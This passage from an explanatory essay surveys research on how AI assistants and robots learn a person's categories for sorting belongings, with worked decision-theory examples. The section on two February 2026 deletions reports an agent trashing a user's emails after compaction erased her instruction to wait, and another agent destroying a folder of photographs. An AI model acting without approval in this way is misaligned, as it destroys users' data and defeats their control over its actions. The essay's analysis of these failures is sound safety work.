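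Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, also draw on other people's preferences. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so one answer can help predict another. Their system considers 15 possible preferences for a task and asks five questions. A typical user cares about only two to four of those preferences. By the study's measure, the system's responses matched users' preferences 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent for a language model that had learned to ask questions by trial and error.

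Most of the gain came from knowing which preferences go together. Choosing each question based on the previous answers saved about one more question per conversation. The users were simulated, so they always had a settled preference to report, and Ruth may not always have one. Asking can also do harm. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation in which 29 percent of language models' attempts to learn a user's preferences made the response worse than a generic one.

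### Asking whose it is

For personal possessions, asking about an object's history can be more useful than asking where to put it. *Toward Ownership Understanding of Objects* (Hashimoto, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that asks who owns things and chooses its questions by information gain. The system assumes that one person's belongings tend to lie close together and look alike, so learning who owns a red cup also changes its estimate of who owns the red book beside it. A statistical model selects the object to ask about, and a language model only words the question.

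The robot first uses a language model to guess which objects the whole household shares, and it never asks about those. This saved questions in a simple simulated home with 12 objects. In a harder one with 20 objects, the language model wrongly classified the boxes as shared, so the robot never asked about them and learned less than a version that didn't use the language model's guesses. Giving such objects a low prior instead of excluding them would have been safer, because later evidence could have corrected a wrong guess.

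In a real laboratory with 48 objects and seven people, choosing questions by expected information gain was only slightly better than choosing at random. People owned similar things and shared workspaces, so even the answer to the best available question revealed little about other objects. The system also assumes that people always answer correctly.

A later system by some of the same researchers asks less often. In *Whose Is This?* (2026), Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues use a language model to infer who might own an object from each person's role in the household and the record of who has used it. The system asks only if several owners remain plausible. It can distinguish owning from borrowing, as when a child uses a parent's computer, and it identified the exact set of owners for 98.8 percent of objects in a simulated home.

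*COOL* (2026) describes a robot that learns who owns what by watching people handle things over a long period, without asking them anything. This suits mugs and laptops, and the robot can notice when an object changes owners. But a stopped watch at the bottom of a box may go untouched for years. Ruth could tell the assistant in a few words that it once belonged to her father, which a robot wouldn't learn by observation.

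### Asking while the object is in hand

A useful question can still come at a bad time, which Hu and colleagues tested with EgoAsk, their smart-glasses system. A language model identifies what a household robot might later do with an object and which personal facts could change the robot's choice. For each fact, it generates two possible answers and describes how they would lead to different actions. The system removes questions it already has answers to, then scores each remaining one from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the user is doing and from 0 to 2 for usefulness to the robot. It multiplies the two scores and asks the question with the highest result. This rule is rougher than calculating information gain, but it also avoids questions whose answers would make no difference.

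Eighteen people tidied three sets of five objects in a laboratory furnished like a home. In one round they decided what to teach the robot, in another the robot asked questions afterward, and in the third EgoAsk asked questions while they handled the objects. They rated several kinds of burden from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

| Burden | User decides what to teach | Questions afterward | Questions during the task |
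|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what the robot still needs to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Recalling the circumstances of handling an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

People had to reconstruct less of the context when EgoAsk asked during the task. One said there was nothing to recall because "the thing is right in my hand". EgoAsk may also have interrupted them more, but the difference among the three conditions could be chance. Overall workload hardly differed. Eleven of the 18 participants ranked EgoAsk first, five preferred to be asked afterward, and two preferred to decide for themselves.

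Delays seem to have caused some of the interruptions. One participant had already moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about the first. Others liked to finish the job and answer in comfort. People who were asked afterward also got all the questions at once, away from the table, so the later timing may not be the only reason they found it harder to remember.

The interviews suggest that asking about use gets people to share information they wouldn't volunteer. One participant hadn't thought to explain which cup was for which drink. Another said they would rarely have mentioned how they use an object or where they keep it.

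However, Hu and colleagues didn't measure whether the robot learned the right things or how much it still needed to learn. The researchers also supplied the objects and asked participants to treat them as their own, so nobody had to explain an object with personal history, such as a father's watch.

### Is it better to ask about the purpose directly?

Ruth changed her mind about the stub, the cable and the chipped mug because she was moving. Asking her "What are you clearing this out for?" would have settled all three. If two goals are equally likely and she answers correctly, her answer provides one bit of information, more than three times as much as Nora's answer about the watch.

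People's descriptions of their categories predict their judgments only weakly, which is the argument against asking directly. How much this matters depends on how often the answer is right. For a question with two equally likely answers, a reply that is right with probability *r* provides 1 − H(*r*) bits of information, where H is the binary entropy function.

| Chance that the direct answer is right | Information gained |
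|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 80% | 0.28 bits |
| 63% | 0.05 bits |

A direct question is therefore more useful than the question about Nora's watch only if people answer it correctly more than 80 percent of the time. In the study by Durstewitz and Buehler, people's own definitions predicted 63 percent of their choices. That figure measures something slightly different, but if stated criteria were no more reliable, asking for a criterion would be less than a fifth as useful as asking about one well-chosen object.

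Ruth may be a poor judge of why she keeps things, but she knows that she is moving on Friday and whose watch it was. It seems sensible to ask directly about goals and facts like these, and to work out the criterion from labels and comparisons. None of these experiments tested that combination on people sorting the same things for different purposes.

Asking about the use of each object is riskier than asking about the goal of the whole job. "What would you use this for?" prompts Ruth to think about usefulness, and she has no use for a watch that doesn't run. If she constructs her preferences as she answers, the question could make the watch look like trash. Li and colleagues found no sign that their interviews changed people's later judgments, but they weren't asking about anything as personal as her father's watch. The question carries the opposite risk for the cable, because nearly anyone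 can think of a use for a spare cable but, like the quarry owner with his leftover stone, may never get around to it.

An assistant can check whether it has understood a stated goal by asking about one object the goal should affect. If Ruth says she is moving, the assistant could hold up the cable and ask, "Should I leave this out until the van has gone?"

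## Acting under uncertainty and learning from corrections

After a few questions, the assistant still has to decide what to do with every object in the box, and it will rarely be certain. Throwing out a keepsake does far more harm than keeping a piece of trash, so the assistant shouldn't simply go with the more likely category. Instead, it can use decision theory to choose the action with the lowest expected loss. To calculate an action's expected loss, it multiplies the harm of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results.

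### When to throw something out

Suppose that losing a keepsake costs 100 and keeping a piece of trash costs 1. These numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters here. If *p* is the chance that an object is a keepsake, throwing it out has an expected cost of 100*p*, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The assistant should throw it out only if

100*p* < 1 − *p*,

which means that *p* is below 1 in 101, or just under 1 percent. An assistant that is 98 percent sure something is trash should therefore keep it. More generally, if a lost keepsake costs *L* and a piece of clutter costs *C*, the limit is *C*/(*C* + *L*).

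The assistant that had just met an owner gave the ticket stub a 35 percent chance of staying. At that chance, the average penalty is 35 for throwing the stub out and 0.65 for keeping it, so the assistant should keep it. A chipped supermarket mug with the same chance is easy for the owner to replace. If the penalty for losing the mug is only 1, the limit rises to 50 percent, and the assistant can throw it out.

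The assistant can also ask. Suppose the user always answers correctly, and the time and patience a question takes count as a loss of 0.5, whatever the object is. Throwing the object out has a lower expected loss than asking when 100*p* is less than 0.5, or *p* is below 0.5 percent. Keeping it has a lower expected loss than asking when 1 − *p* is less than 0.5, or *p* is above 50 percent. Between these limits, the assistant should ask.

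### Adding a holding box

A third possibility is to leave doubtful things in a box in the hall for a while. If Ruth misses something, she can get it from the box, and the loss might be 2 instead of 100. If using the box adds no loss of its own, setting an object aside has an expected loss of 2*p*, which is less than the loss from asking a question as long as *p* is below 25 percent.

| Chance of a keepsake | Throw out | Keep | Ask | Set aside |
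|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.5 | **0.004** |
| 10% | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | **0.2** |
| 35% | 35 | 0.65 | **0.5** | 0.7 |
| 80% | 80 | **0.2** | 0.5 | 1.6 |

With a free box, the assistant never needs to throw anything out itself and needs to ask only when the chance is between 25 and 50 percent.

But somebody eventually has to empty the box, and any keepsake they overlook gets thrown out. If Ruth does it carelessly and overlooks 5 percent of the keepsakes, the average loss per keepsake is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100, or 6.9. The assistant can then set an item aside without asking only if the chance that it's a keepsake is at most about 7 percent.

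### Wrong answers and too many questions

People also give wrong answers. If an answer is right with probability *r*, and the assistant does what the user says, asking costs

0.5 + (1 − *r*)(100*p* + 1 − *p*).

The second part is the cost of following a wrong answer, which loses a keepsake or keeps a piece of trash. Without a holding box, the limits become:

| Answers that are right | Throw out below | Ask between | Keep above |
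|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% and 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.52% | 0.52% and 25% | 25% |
| 95% | 0.58% | 0.58% and 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 90% | 0.67% | 0.67% and 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 80% | 0.87% | 0.87% and 1.4% | 1.4% |

Asking is never worthwhile if fewer than about 75 percent of answers are right. As answers become less reliable, the highest keepsake probability at which asking is worthwhile falls quickly, because a mistaken "throw it out" carries a penalty of 100. If an object has a 10 percent chance of being a keepsake, the assistant should ask only if it expects more than 96 percent of such answers to be right, and otherwise keep the object. That standard is hard to meet for borderline items, since people changed about a fifth of their answers about them within a month.

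A holding box helps here too. If the assistant sets aside the things the user tells it to throw out, the loss from a wrong answer is at most 2. If the user's answers are right 95 percent of the time, the assistant should then ask when its estimated probability is between 28 and 43 percent, which is close to the range for perfect answers.

Each additional question is also more annoying than the last. If the penalty for asking rises by 0.1 each time, the fifth question has a penalty of 0.9 and is worth asking only about an object with a chance between 0.9 and 10 percent. The sixth is never worth asking, because either keeping the object or throwing it out is always better.

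When questions are limited, it is tempting to spend them on the objects that could go either way. With these costs, that would be a mistake. At 50 percent, keeping the object costs 0.5, the same as asking, so the question saves nothing. At 35 percent it saves 0.15. At 1 percent it saves 0.49, because the assistant can avoid both a small risk of a terrible mistake and a near certainty of keeping trash. (This counts only what the answer does for that one object. An answer that also reveals the user's criterion is worth more.)

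Asking about many objects at once can take even less effort per object. Suppose a pile holds 200 receipts and flyers, each with a 0.4 percent chance of being a keepsake. Judging each item separately, the assistant should throw them all out. But the chance that the pile contains at least one keepsake is 55 percent, and throwing out everything has an expected loss of 80. If looking through the pile would burden Ruth by only 10 on the same scale, the assistant should ask her to do it.

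The rule also relies on probabilities that are hard to verify. To be 95 percent sure that fewer than 0.5 percent of discarded objects are keepsakes, someone would have to check about 600 of them and find no keepsakes. Few users will do that, so a reliable holding box is much more useful to an assistant than a confident estimate.

### Two deletions in February 2026

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw on a computer at home. She asked it to check an inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Instead it began running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. She told it to stop several times from her phone, then ran to the computer to shut it down. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts of 23 February about the incident.

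Yue says the agent lost her instruction to wait. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives her explanation in more detail. Her inbox was so large that it filled the agent's context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. The agent then made room by compressing the earlier part of the session, a step known as compaction, which removed the instruction. The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when she added this one, which may be why it carried on in the same way.

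The accounts differ on how much the agent did. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent trashed and archived hundreds. Either way, the agent's mistake was acting when Yue hadn't approved any deletions, rather than misjudging a category. It would have been wrong to act even if it had correctly guessed what she thought of every email.

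No probability is high enough to override an instruction to wait, because the cost rule applies only to actions that the user has already allowed. It also seems risky to keep such an instruction only in the conversation, where compaction could remove it. If the program that carries out deletions required the user's approval, that requirement would survive compaction.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, which treats the account as an allegation, dates the other deletion to 7 February. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, had asked Claude Cowork to organize his wife's desktop. Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that reads and edits files in folders the user selects. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and Davidov agreed. The agent then deleted a folder containing 15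 years of his wife's photographs.

Davidov said that the agent had tried to rename the folder and deleted it by accident. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, quotes a message in which the agent blamed a script that ran a delete command on a folder assumed to be empty. These explanations differ a little, but in both the agent made a mistake in carrying out the job, rather than deciding that family photographs were trash. Davidov's answer to the agent's question was also fine, but it concerned different files.

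An assistant can therefore judge every object correctly and still destroy something. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that there were over 15,000 photographs. If each lost photograph counts as a loss of 100, losing the folder is a loss of 1.5 million. Even if an operation like renaming the folder had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying it, the expected loss would be 150, so the assistant should copy the folder first. Asking more questions about which files were trash wouldn't have reduced this risk.

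The agent had deleted the photographs through the command line, which bypassed the computer's trash folder, and they were no longer in the iCloud folder either. They survived because Apple happens to keep files deleted from iCloud Drive for 30 days, and its support staff showed Davidov how to restore them. If nobody had opened the folder until April, it would probably have been too late to recover them.

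### What to store after a correction

A correction can also improve later decisions, depending on what the assistant stores. When Ruth says "Not the watch!", the assistant could record a label, a rule or a purpose. That choice affects how it later handles a free watch from a cereal box and a dried-up pen that belonged to her father.

| What it stores | The note | Cereal-box watch | Father's pen |
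|---|---|---|---|
| A label | "Keep this watch." | no guidance | no guidance |
| A rule | "Keep watches." | keep | no guidance |
| A purpose | "When she makes room, she keeps things that tie her to somebody. The watch was her father's." | throw out | keep |

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PAHF that stores preferences as short notes in ordinary language. When a user makes a request, PAHF retrieves the notes closest in meaning to the request and the scene. If the request is ambiguous and no note helps, it asks the user a question. It then acts, and the user corrects it if the result is wrong.

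A language model checks whether the correction contains personal information, so that it doesn't store a "thank you" in memory. It then condenses the correction into a new note. If the new note is similar enough to an existing one, the model merges the two and replaces the old text. Otherwise it adds the new note. In one example, an agent learns that a user, Kate, likes Coke, then that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and later that she has switched to coffee.

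To test this, Liang and colleagues simulated users whose preferences changed halfway through. Forty users at home asked for things like drinks and snacks or wanted them put away, and 20 others shopped for products such as laptops. The agent first learned each user's preferences, then faced new tasks with no help. The preferences then changed, and the agent had another chance to learn before a final test. In the home, many of the new preferences reversed the old ones. For example, one user who used to drink herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink.

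| Agent | Home, before the change | Home, after it | Shopping, before the change | Shopping, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory and questions | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Memory and corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Memory, questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the home, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory. Once it had a note about someone's favorite drink, it no longer treated the request as ambiguous, so it stopped asking and kept bringing the old favorite. The problem was smaller in shopping, where the agent that could only ask questions improved after the change.

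Adding questions to corrections made little difference to the final scores in the home, and the half-point gap after the change could easily be chance. Questions mainly prevented mistakes early on, before the agent had learned anything. How much that matters depends on the job. Bringing somebody the wrong drink does almost no harm, but an assistant that learns about keepsakes by throwing them out incurs a penalty of 100 for each mistake.

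The same problem limits a mathematical result in the paper. Liang and colleagues prove that, on requests that seem unambiguous, an agent that updates its memory after every error makes at most one mistake per change of preference, while an agent that ignores corrections can keep making mistakes indefinitely. The proof assumes that a single correction is enough to identify the right action. One mistake per change is an excellent guarantee for drinks, but if Ruth starts to care about ticket stubs, the one mistake could be putting a stub in the recycling. A correction can only save that stub if it comes while the stub is still in the holding box.

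The simulated users also gave unusually helpful corrections. When one switched from herbal tea to coffee, the user explained that the old preference had changed and named the new one. Ruth would probably just say "Not the watch!" and leave the assistant to work out the rest. PAHF also doesn't handle mistaken corrections, which Liang and colleagues leave for later work.

The choice of model also affects the scores. The main tests used GPT-4o as the agent. With the newer GPT-4.1, the full system's scores in the home rose to 82.3 percent before the change and 78.8 percent after it.

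### Having a memory and using it

A good note helps only if the assistant retrieves and uses it. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* introduced MEMENTO, which tests this for objects with personal meanings and for routines. A simulated robot first gets an instruction that contains everything it needs, such as which cup is the user's favorite and where to put it. Later it gets the same job in a shorter form, such as "my favorite cup", with a similar cup placed nearby as a distraction. The robot can succeed only by using what it learned the first time.

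| Model | Told everything | Needs one memory | Needs two memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |

These models are several generations old, so current ones may well do better. But the test made the task easier by always including the right memory among the five that the robot received, so most of the drop came from failing to use information it already had.

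The robots were fairly good at remembering what a single object meant to its owner, but much worse at routines that involved several objects and places. They often fell back on common sense. One robot put toys on a table in the TV room, although it had a memory that its user kept them on a bench at playtime. This kind of failure is worrying for Ruth's box, because a watch that doesn't run is probably trash by common sense, and the stored note is the only evidence that it isn't.

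Success fell as the number of retrieved memories increased, because the models had more irrelevant text to search through. But retrieving too few can miss the right memory. In a realistic search, the right memory was among the top five 96.5 percent of the time, but among the top three only 86.1 percent of the time. A separate profile of the user did help. It linked objects, routines and places, and left out the details of past sessions. This let the robot change one part of a routine, such as adding a red mug to the morning coffee, without rewriting everything else.

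MEMENTO also gives a reason to be cautious about the assurance Yue's agent gave her. The agent apologized and reported that it had stored a hard rule to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. Windows Central quotes it as saying "It won't happen again." A note in memory is safer than an instruction in a conversation that may be compressed, but it works only if the agent retrieves it and follows it every time.

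*RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, requires robots to apply a household's categories but not to learn them. It evaluates robots in 50 simulated home layouts and supplies the household's habits in advance, including where belongings go and how to sort waste. In one task, the robot has to touch the only recyclable item on a table, and the instructions define what counts as recyclable, such as clean glass containers and dry cardboard.

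| Coding agent controlling the robot | Chose the right object from context | Points earned for tidying a room |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 38.3% | 17.4% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | 60.0% | 9.5% |
| Antigravity CLI with Gemini 4 Argon | 80.0% | 6.0% |

The middle column covers choosing drinks, snacks and personal belongings as well as waste. The agent that was best at choosing objects was the worst at tidying, so knowing where things belong wasn't the main obstacle. Across the open-ended tasks, 82 percent of the problems that Mao and colleagues identified were physical difficulties with moving and positioning. The low tidying scores are therefore weak evidence about whether these models could learn Ruth's categories, though they suggest that a robot clearing her box in 2026 would be quite likely to drop the mug.

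### An exception, a new goal or a lasting change?

After a correction, the assistant should recheck what it has discarded, even if it doesn't yet know why the person made the correction. Suppose the assistant believed that Ruth judges by use, and gave her father's pen a 0.3 percent chance of being a keepsake. That was below its 0.5 percent limit for discarding things, so it threw the pen out. Then Ruth takes the watch back out of the discard pile. If this raises the chance that she judges by personal ties to even 5 percent, and she would certainly keep the pen in that case, the chance that the pen is a keepsake is now at least 5 percent, ten times the limit. The assistant should take the pen back out of the trash and reconsider it.

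Deciding what to change in memory is harder. For example, an assistant has learned how Ruth clears a cupboard but doesn't know that she is about to move. It puts the spare cable on the discard pile, and she says, "Leave the cable." Her correction has at least three possible explanations, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Chipped mug, this week | Another spare cable, after the move |
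|---|---|---|
| Exception: there is something special about this cable | throw out | throw out |
| New goal: she needs it until she has moved | keep | throw out |
| Lasting change: she now keeps whatever works | keep | keep |

If the cable is an exception, perhaps because it belongs to her brother, the assistant should record that fact about the cable and leave her criterion unchanged. If she has a new goal, it should add a second note and keep the old one, since she will probably clear cupboards again. It should replace the old note only if the change is lasting, and even then it could keep the old note with an end date in case she changes back.

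A system that merges similar notes can easily confuse these cases. "Throws out spare cables" and "wants the spare cable left out" are about the same object, so the system might well merge them. Liang and colleagues published a run that illustrates the risk, using the agent that learned from corrections but couldn't ask questions. Before a user called Avery switched to coffee, the notes the agent retrieved included herbal tea as a favorite and iced tea when thirsty. After the switch, the agent saw only the coffee. The run doesn't show whether the system had overwritten the iced tea exception or left it out of the summary.

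One of PAHF's prompts asks a language model whether a user's preference has changed. It tells the model to look for phrases such as "changed my mind about" and "but now", and to answer no if the user is only adding a condition, such as liking something when tired. This works when people are explicit. But if Ruth says "I never use that cable, but now I need it", she uses one of the listed phrases even though she means only this week.

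Her later choices are better evidence. As an invented example, suppose the assistant starts with a 50 percent chance of an exception, 30 percent for a new goal and 20 percent for a lasting change, and each prediction in the table comes true 90 percent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

| Explanation | After "Leave the cable" | She also keeps the chipped mug | After the move, she throws out another cable |
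|---|---|---|---|
| Exception | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| New goal | 30% | 54% | 79% |
| Lasting change | 20% | 36% | 6% |

The assistant eventually recognizes the new goal, but it isn't reasonably sure until after the move. If it had asked about the purpose at the start and stored "Ruth is moving on Friday", it might have begun with a probability of 80 percent for a new goal and 10 percent for each of the others. Keeping the chipped mug would then have raised the probability of a new goal to 88 percent straight away.

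Storing the purpose also helps with retrieval. In the autumn, when Ruth asks the assistant to clear a shelf in the new apartment, a search for notes about cables will probably find both the old one and the one from the move. If they contain only "throw out" and "keep", they contradict each other, and the assistant may trust the newer one. If they also record why she was sorting, the assistant can see that the newer one was for a move that ended months ago.

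Sometimes it is quickest to ask Ruth, "Is that just until you've moved?" Her answer determines what to do with both the note and the cable.

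## Learned personal categories versus a standard scheme

To learn one person's categories, an assistant needs examples, answers, corrections and a reliable memory. A developer could avoid all this by using a standard scheme, which gives every user the same categories. Nothing a user does changes which categories exist or what belongs in them. Such a scheme is also called a default ontology, but the name is slightly misleading because people can usually change a default. In Gmail's Priority Inbox, for example, each user's own behavior gradually overrode the shared model.

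Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Daniel judges keepsakes by personal ties and a 10 percent chance that he judges them by use. He then keeps a cable and throws out a watch, and each choice is four times as likely if he judges by use as if he judges by ties. Together, the two choices raise the probability that he judges by use to 64 percent. A standard scheme based on ties in effect gives "use" a prior of zero, which Bayes' rule can't raise no matter how many such choices Daniel makes.

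### What a slider can't change

Some standard schemes let users adjust them. Instagram has a slider for sensitive content that starts at "normal" and lets people choose "more" or "less", according to *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025). Users can move the cutoff, but Instagram decides what makes one post more sensitive than another.

A keepsake slider that ranked objects by ties, as Ruth does, would have six settings for her box. The table shows how many of the six objects each setting sorts correctly.

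| The slider keeps | Ruth, clearing a cupboard | Ruth, moving house | Daniel, clearing a cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Daughter's mug | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Also the letters | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Also the watch | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Also the stub | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Everything | 4 | 5 | 3 |

One setting matches exactly what Ruth wants when she clears the cupboard. For Daniel, no setting gets more than three objects right, which he could expect from tossing a coin. In the week of the move, Ruth's best option is to have the assistant keep everything, so it is no more useful to her than if it were switched off.

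A second slider, for usefulness, would solve the problem for this box. If the assistant keeps whatever scores above either cutoff, each of the three sorts can be reproduced with its own pair of settings. But Ruth would have to reset both sliders when she moved, and the designer would have to think of usefulness in advance. Someone choosing things for a family album would need a third slider.

In 2021, Intel demonstrated Bleep, a tool that filtered voice chat in games and had a separate slider for each type of abuse, such as aggression and misogyny. In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed screenshots of Bleep to 24 social media users, who also tried four simpler controls on a simulated feed. One participant couldn't tell whether a misogynistic insult would be filtered if she allowed name-calling but blocked misogyny.

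Most participants preferred sliders to a plain on-off switch, but they found "toxicity" hard to interpret. One looked at two insulting comments and couldn't see why the slider treated one as worse. Moving the slider can't fix that, because the complaint is about the ranking. The feed should also have been an easy case, because the researchers had left out the comments people disagree about most, using only those whose five earlier ratings differed by at most one point on a five-point scale.

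What participants wanted to hide also depended on what they would do with it. One woman who had received rape threats thought it important to see threatening posts because they could warn her of danger offline. Another wanted to see misogynistic posts from accounts she followed so that she could unfollow them. Both might agree with a platform about what counts as a threat or as misogyny and still not want those posts hidden. Jhaver and colleagues deliberately recruited people likely to benefit from such tools, so the interviews don't show how common these complaints are.

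### Reading values from behavior

An assistant that uses the wrong categories can also misjudge what a person cares about. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, analyzed this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, a method of working out what people want from what they do. The method represents a person's wants as a reward function *R*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. If ζ is the sequence of actions an observer has seen, Bayes' rule gives

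P(*R* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*) P(*R*).

The observer calculates P(ζ | *R*) by multiplying together the probabilities that somebody who wanted *R* would take each action. It can then use the inferred wants to predict behavior in new situations. For example, an observer who has seen somebody avoid spinach at home can predict what they will avoid in a restaurant.

The calculation normally assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of the world. In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she thinks the building is locked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

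Rane and colleagues propose inferring her picture of the world along with her wants. Write *T* for how the world really works and *T̃* for the simplified version that a person plans with, which they call a construal. The observer then calculates

P(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) P(*R*, *T̃*).

They also derive a limit on how much worse an observer can do by ignoring construals. The limit is proportional to the largest reward, the mismatch between *T* and *T̃*, and γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is how much the person values each future step relative to the one before. This last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the limit allows very large errors when people plan far ahead. The limit describes the worst case, and typical errors could be much smaller.

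A test of the method simulated people walking through three small mazes toward a pink or a yellow goal. Some of the walls had gaps that a walker might not notice. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but overlooked the gaps, so they reached the pink goal in only one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. The standard method confidently inferred that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink.

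Then 100 people watched the same routes and judged what each walker preferred. In the hardest case, 70 percent answered correctly, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the other three. Their judgments correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard one, but each correlation is based on only four cases. They had been told in the instructions that walkers might not notice the gaps and would always choose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this information when they are given it, but not that they would think of it themselves.

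The same reasoning applies to Daniel's watch. Suppose an assistant is 90 percent sure that Daniel cared about his father and 50 percent sure that he sees objects as reminders of people. Someone who cared and sees objects that way would have a 10 percent chance of throwing out the watch, and anyone else would have a 90 percent chance. If the assistant assumes that everyone sees objects as reminders, finding the watch in the trash lowers its estimate that Daniel cared to 50 percent. If it considers both possibilities, its estimate falls only to 83 percent. It also becomes 83 percent sure that Daniel doesn't see objects as reminders, which is more useful for dealing with the rest of his box.

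Alice has made a mistake, and she would change her route if someone told her about the door. An assistant should learn what she wants without copying her mistake. Daniel already knows whose watch it was, so an assistant has no correction to offer him and should sort his things by his categories.

Joint inference also has to work out more from the same behavior. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) describes even ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as under-constrained, because many different wants can explain what a person did. The maze where the walker could reach both goals without using a gap showed which goal they preferred. In the other two mazes, someone who overlooked the gaps would have gone to the yellow goal whichever they preferred. Rane and colleagues also told the joint method which features a walker might overlook, and they acknowledge that a real setting has countless more.

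### How much do people need to share?

In a later essay, *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that AI systems and people must share concepts before anyone can align their values. For example, a young child will think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult could both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about whether they had done so.

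The essay proposes holding AI systems to the standard of what people can reasonably expect one another to understand by a word. Studies of people would establish these expectations, and conversation would refine them. For instance, most people might picture an apple as red, but they easily switch when somebody mentions a green one.

This works well for "apple", but it can't settle whether the watch is a keepsake, because Ruth and Daniel disagree and are both reasonable. A reasonable person would know that people differ about keepsakes, and would ask. The essay's argument therefore favors a shared default that conversation can change, rather than a standard scheme. The essay reports no experiment, so how much an assistant and its user need to share remains open.

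*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) defines concept alignment more narrowly. A model aligns with a particular user by using Bayesian inference to adjust its parameters until its concepts match a set of correct labels. If the labels come from Daniel, the model learns his categories. But the definition treats the labels as correct, and people change many of their answers about borderline items within a month.

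### The case for shared categories

Setting up personal categories takes work that many people don't want to do. One participant interviewed by Jhaver and colleagues described coming home tired and thinking, "Nope I don't want to click so much." Another said configuring filters felt like doing engineering for free. Participants also pointed out that children and people who struggle with technology may not be able to choose settings at all.

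Fixed rules are also easier to predict. Participants understood word filters at once, because a filter hides every comment that contains the word. Controls that learn can be frustrating by comparison. People interviewed for *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) had to guess which of their actions mattered, give many examples and wait for results. One found that asking TikTok to show less of something tended to bring more of it. If an assistant always empties the blue basket and never touches anything else, Ruth can protect the watch by keeping it out of the basket, even if the assistant has no information about her father.

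Shared categories matter even more when people live together. Suppose Ruth and Daniel shared a house and a single box, and each judged the six objects as they judged their own. If the assistant threw out whatever either of them called trash, only the letters would be left. If it threw out only what both called trash, it would throw out nothing and the cupboard would stay full. Even if the assistant learned each person's categories perfectly, it would still need a rule that both of them accepted.

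Some categories also affect people outside the home. If Ruth puts a can of solvent in with the paper, it could injure someone at the sorting plant. Under the European Union's waste directive, whether a thing is waste depends on its holder, but whether that waste is hazardous depends on its properties, and the official list of hazardous waste is binding. The directive also required countries to set up separate collection for at least paper, metal, plastic and glass by 2015. Ruth can therefore decide whether a glass jar is trash, but she can't reclassify it as another material.

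Even the hazardous list allows exceptions. A country can treat unlisted waste as hazardous if it has a hazardous property, and can treat listed waste as harmless if there is evidence that it has none. This is an override based on facts about the waste, and nobody's preferences count. (Nor may anyone dilute hazardous waste to get it below the threshold.)

Courts also can't treat a holder's intention to discard something as purely subjective. UK Human Rights Blog's *Rejected consumer goods* (2019) explains that they have to interpret it in light of the directive's aim of protecting health and the environment. The post discusses a case about returned electrical appliances that were a burden to the retailers but had value to Tronex, the company shipping them abroad.

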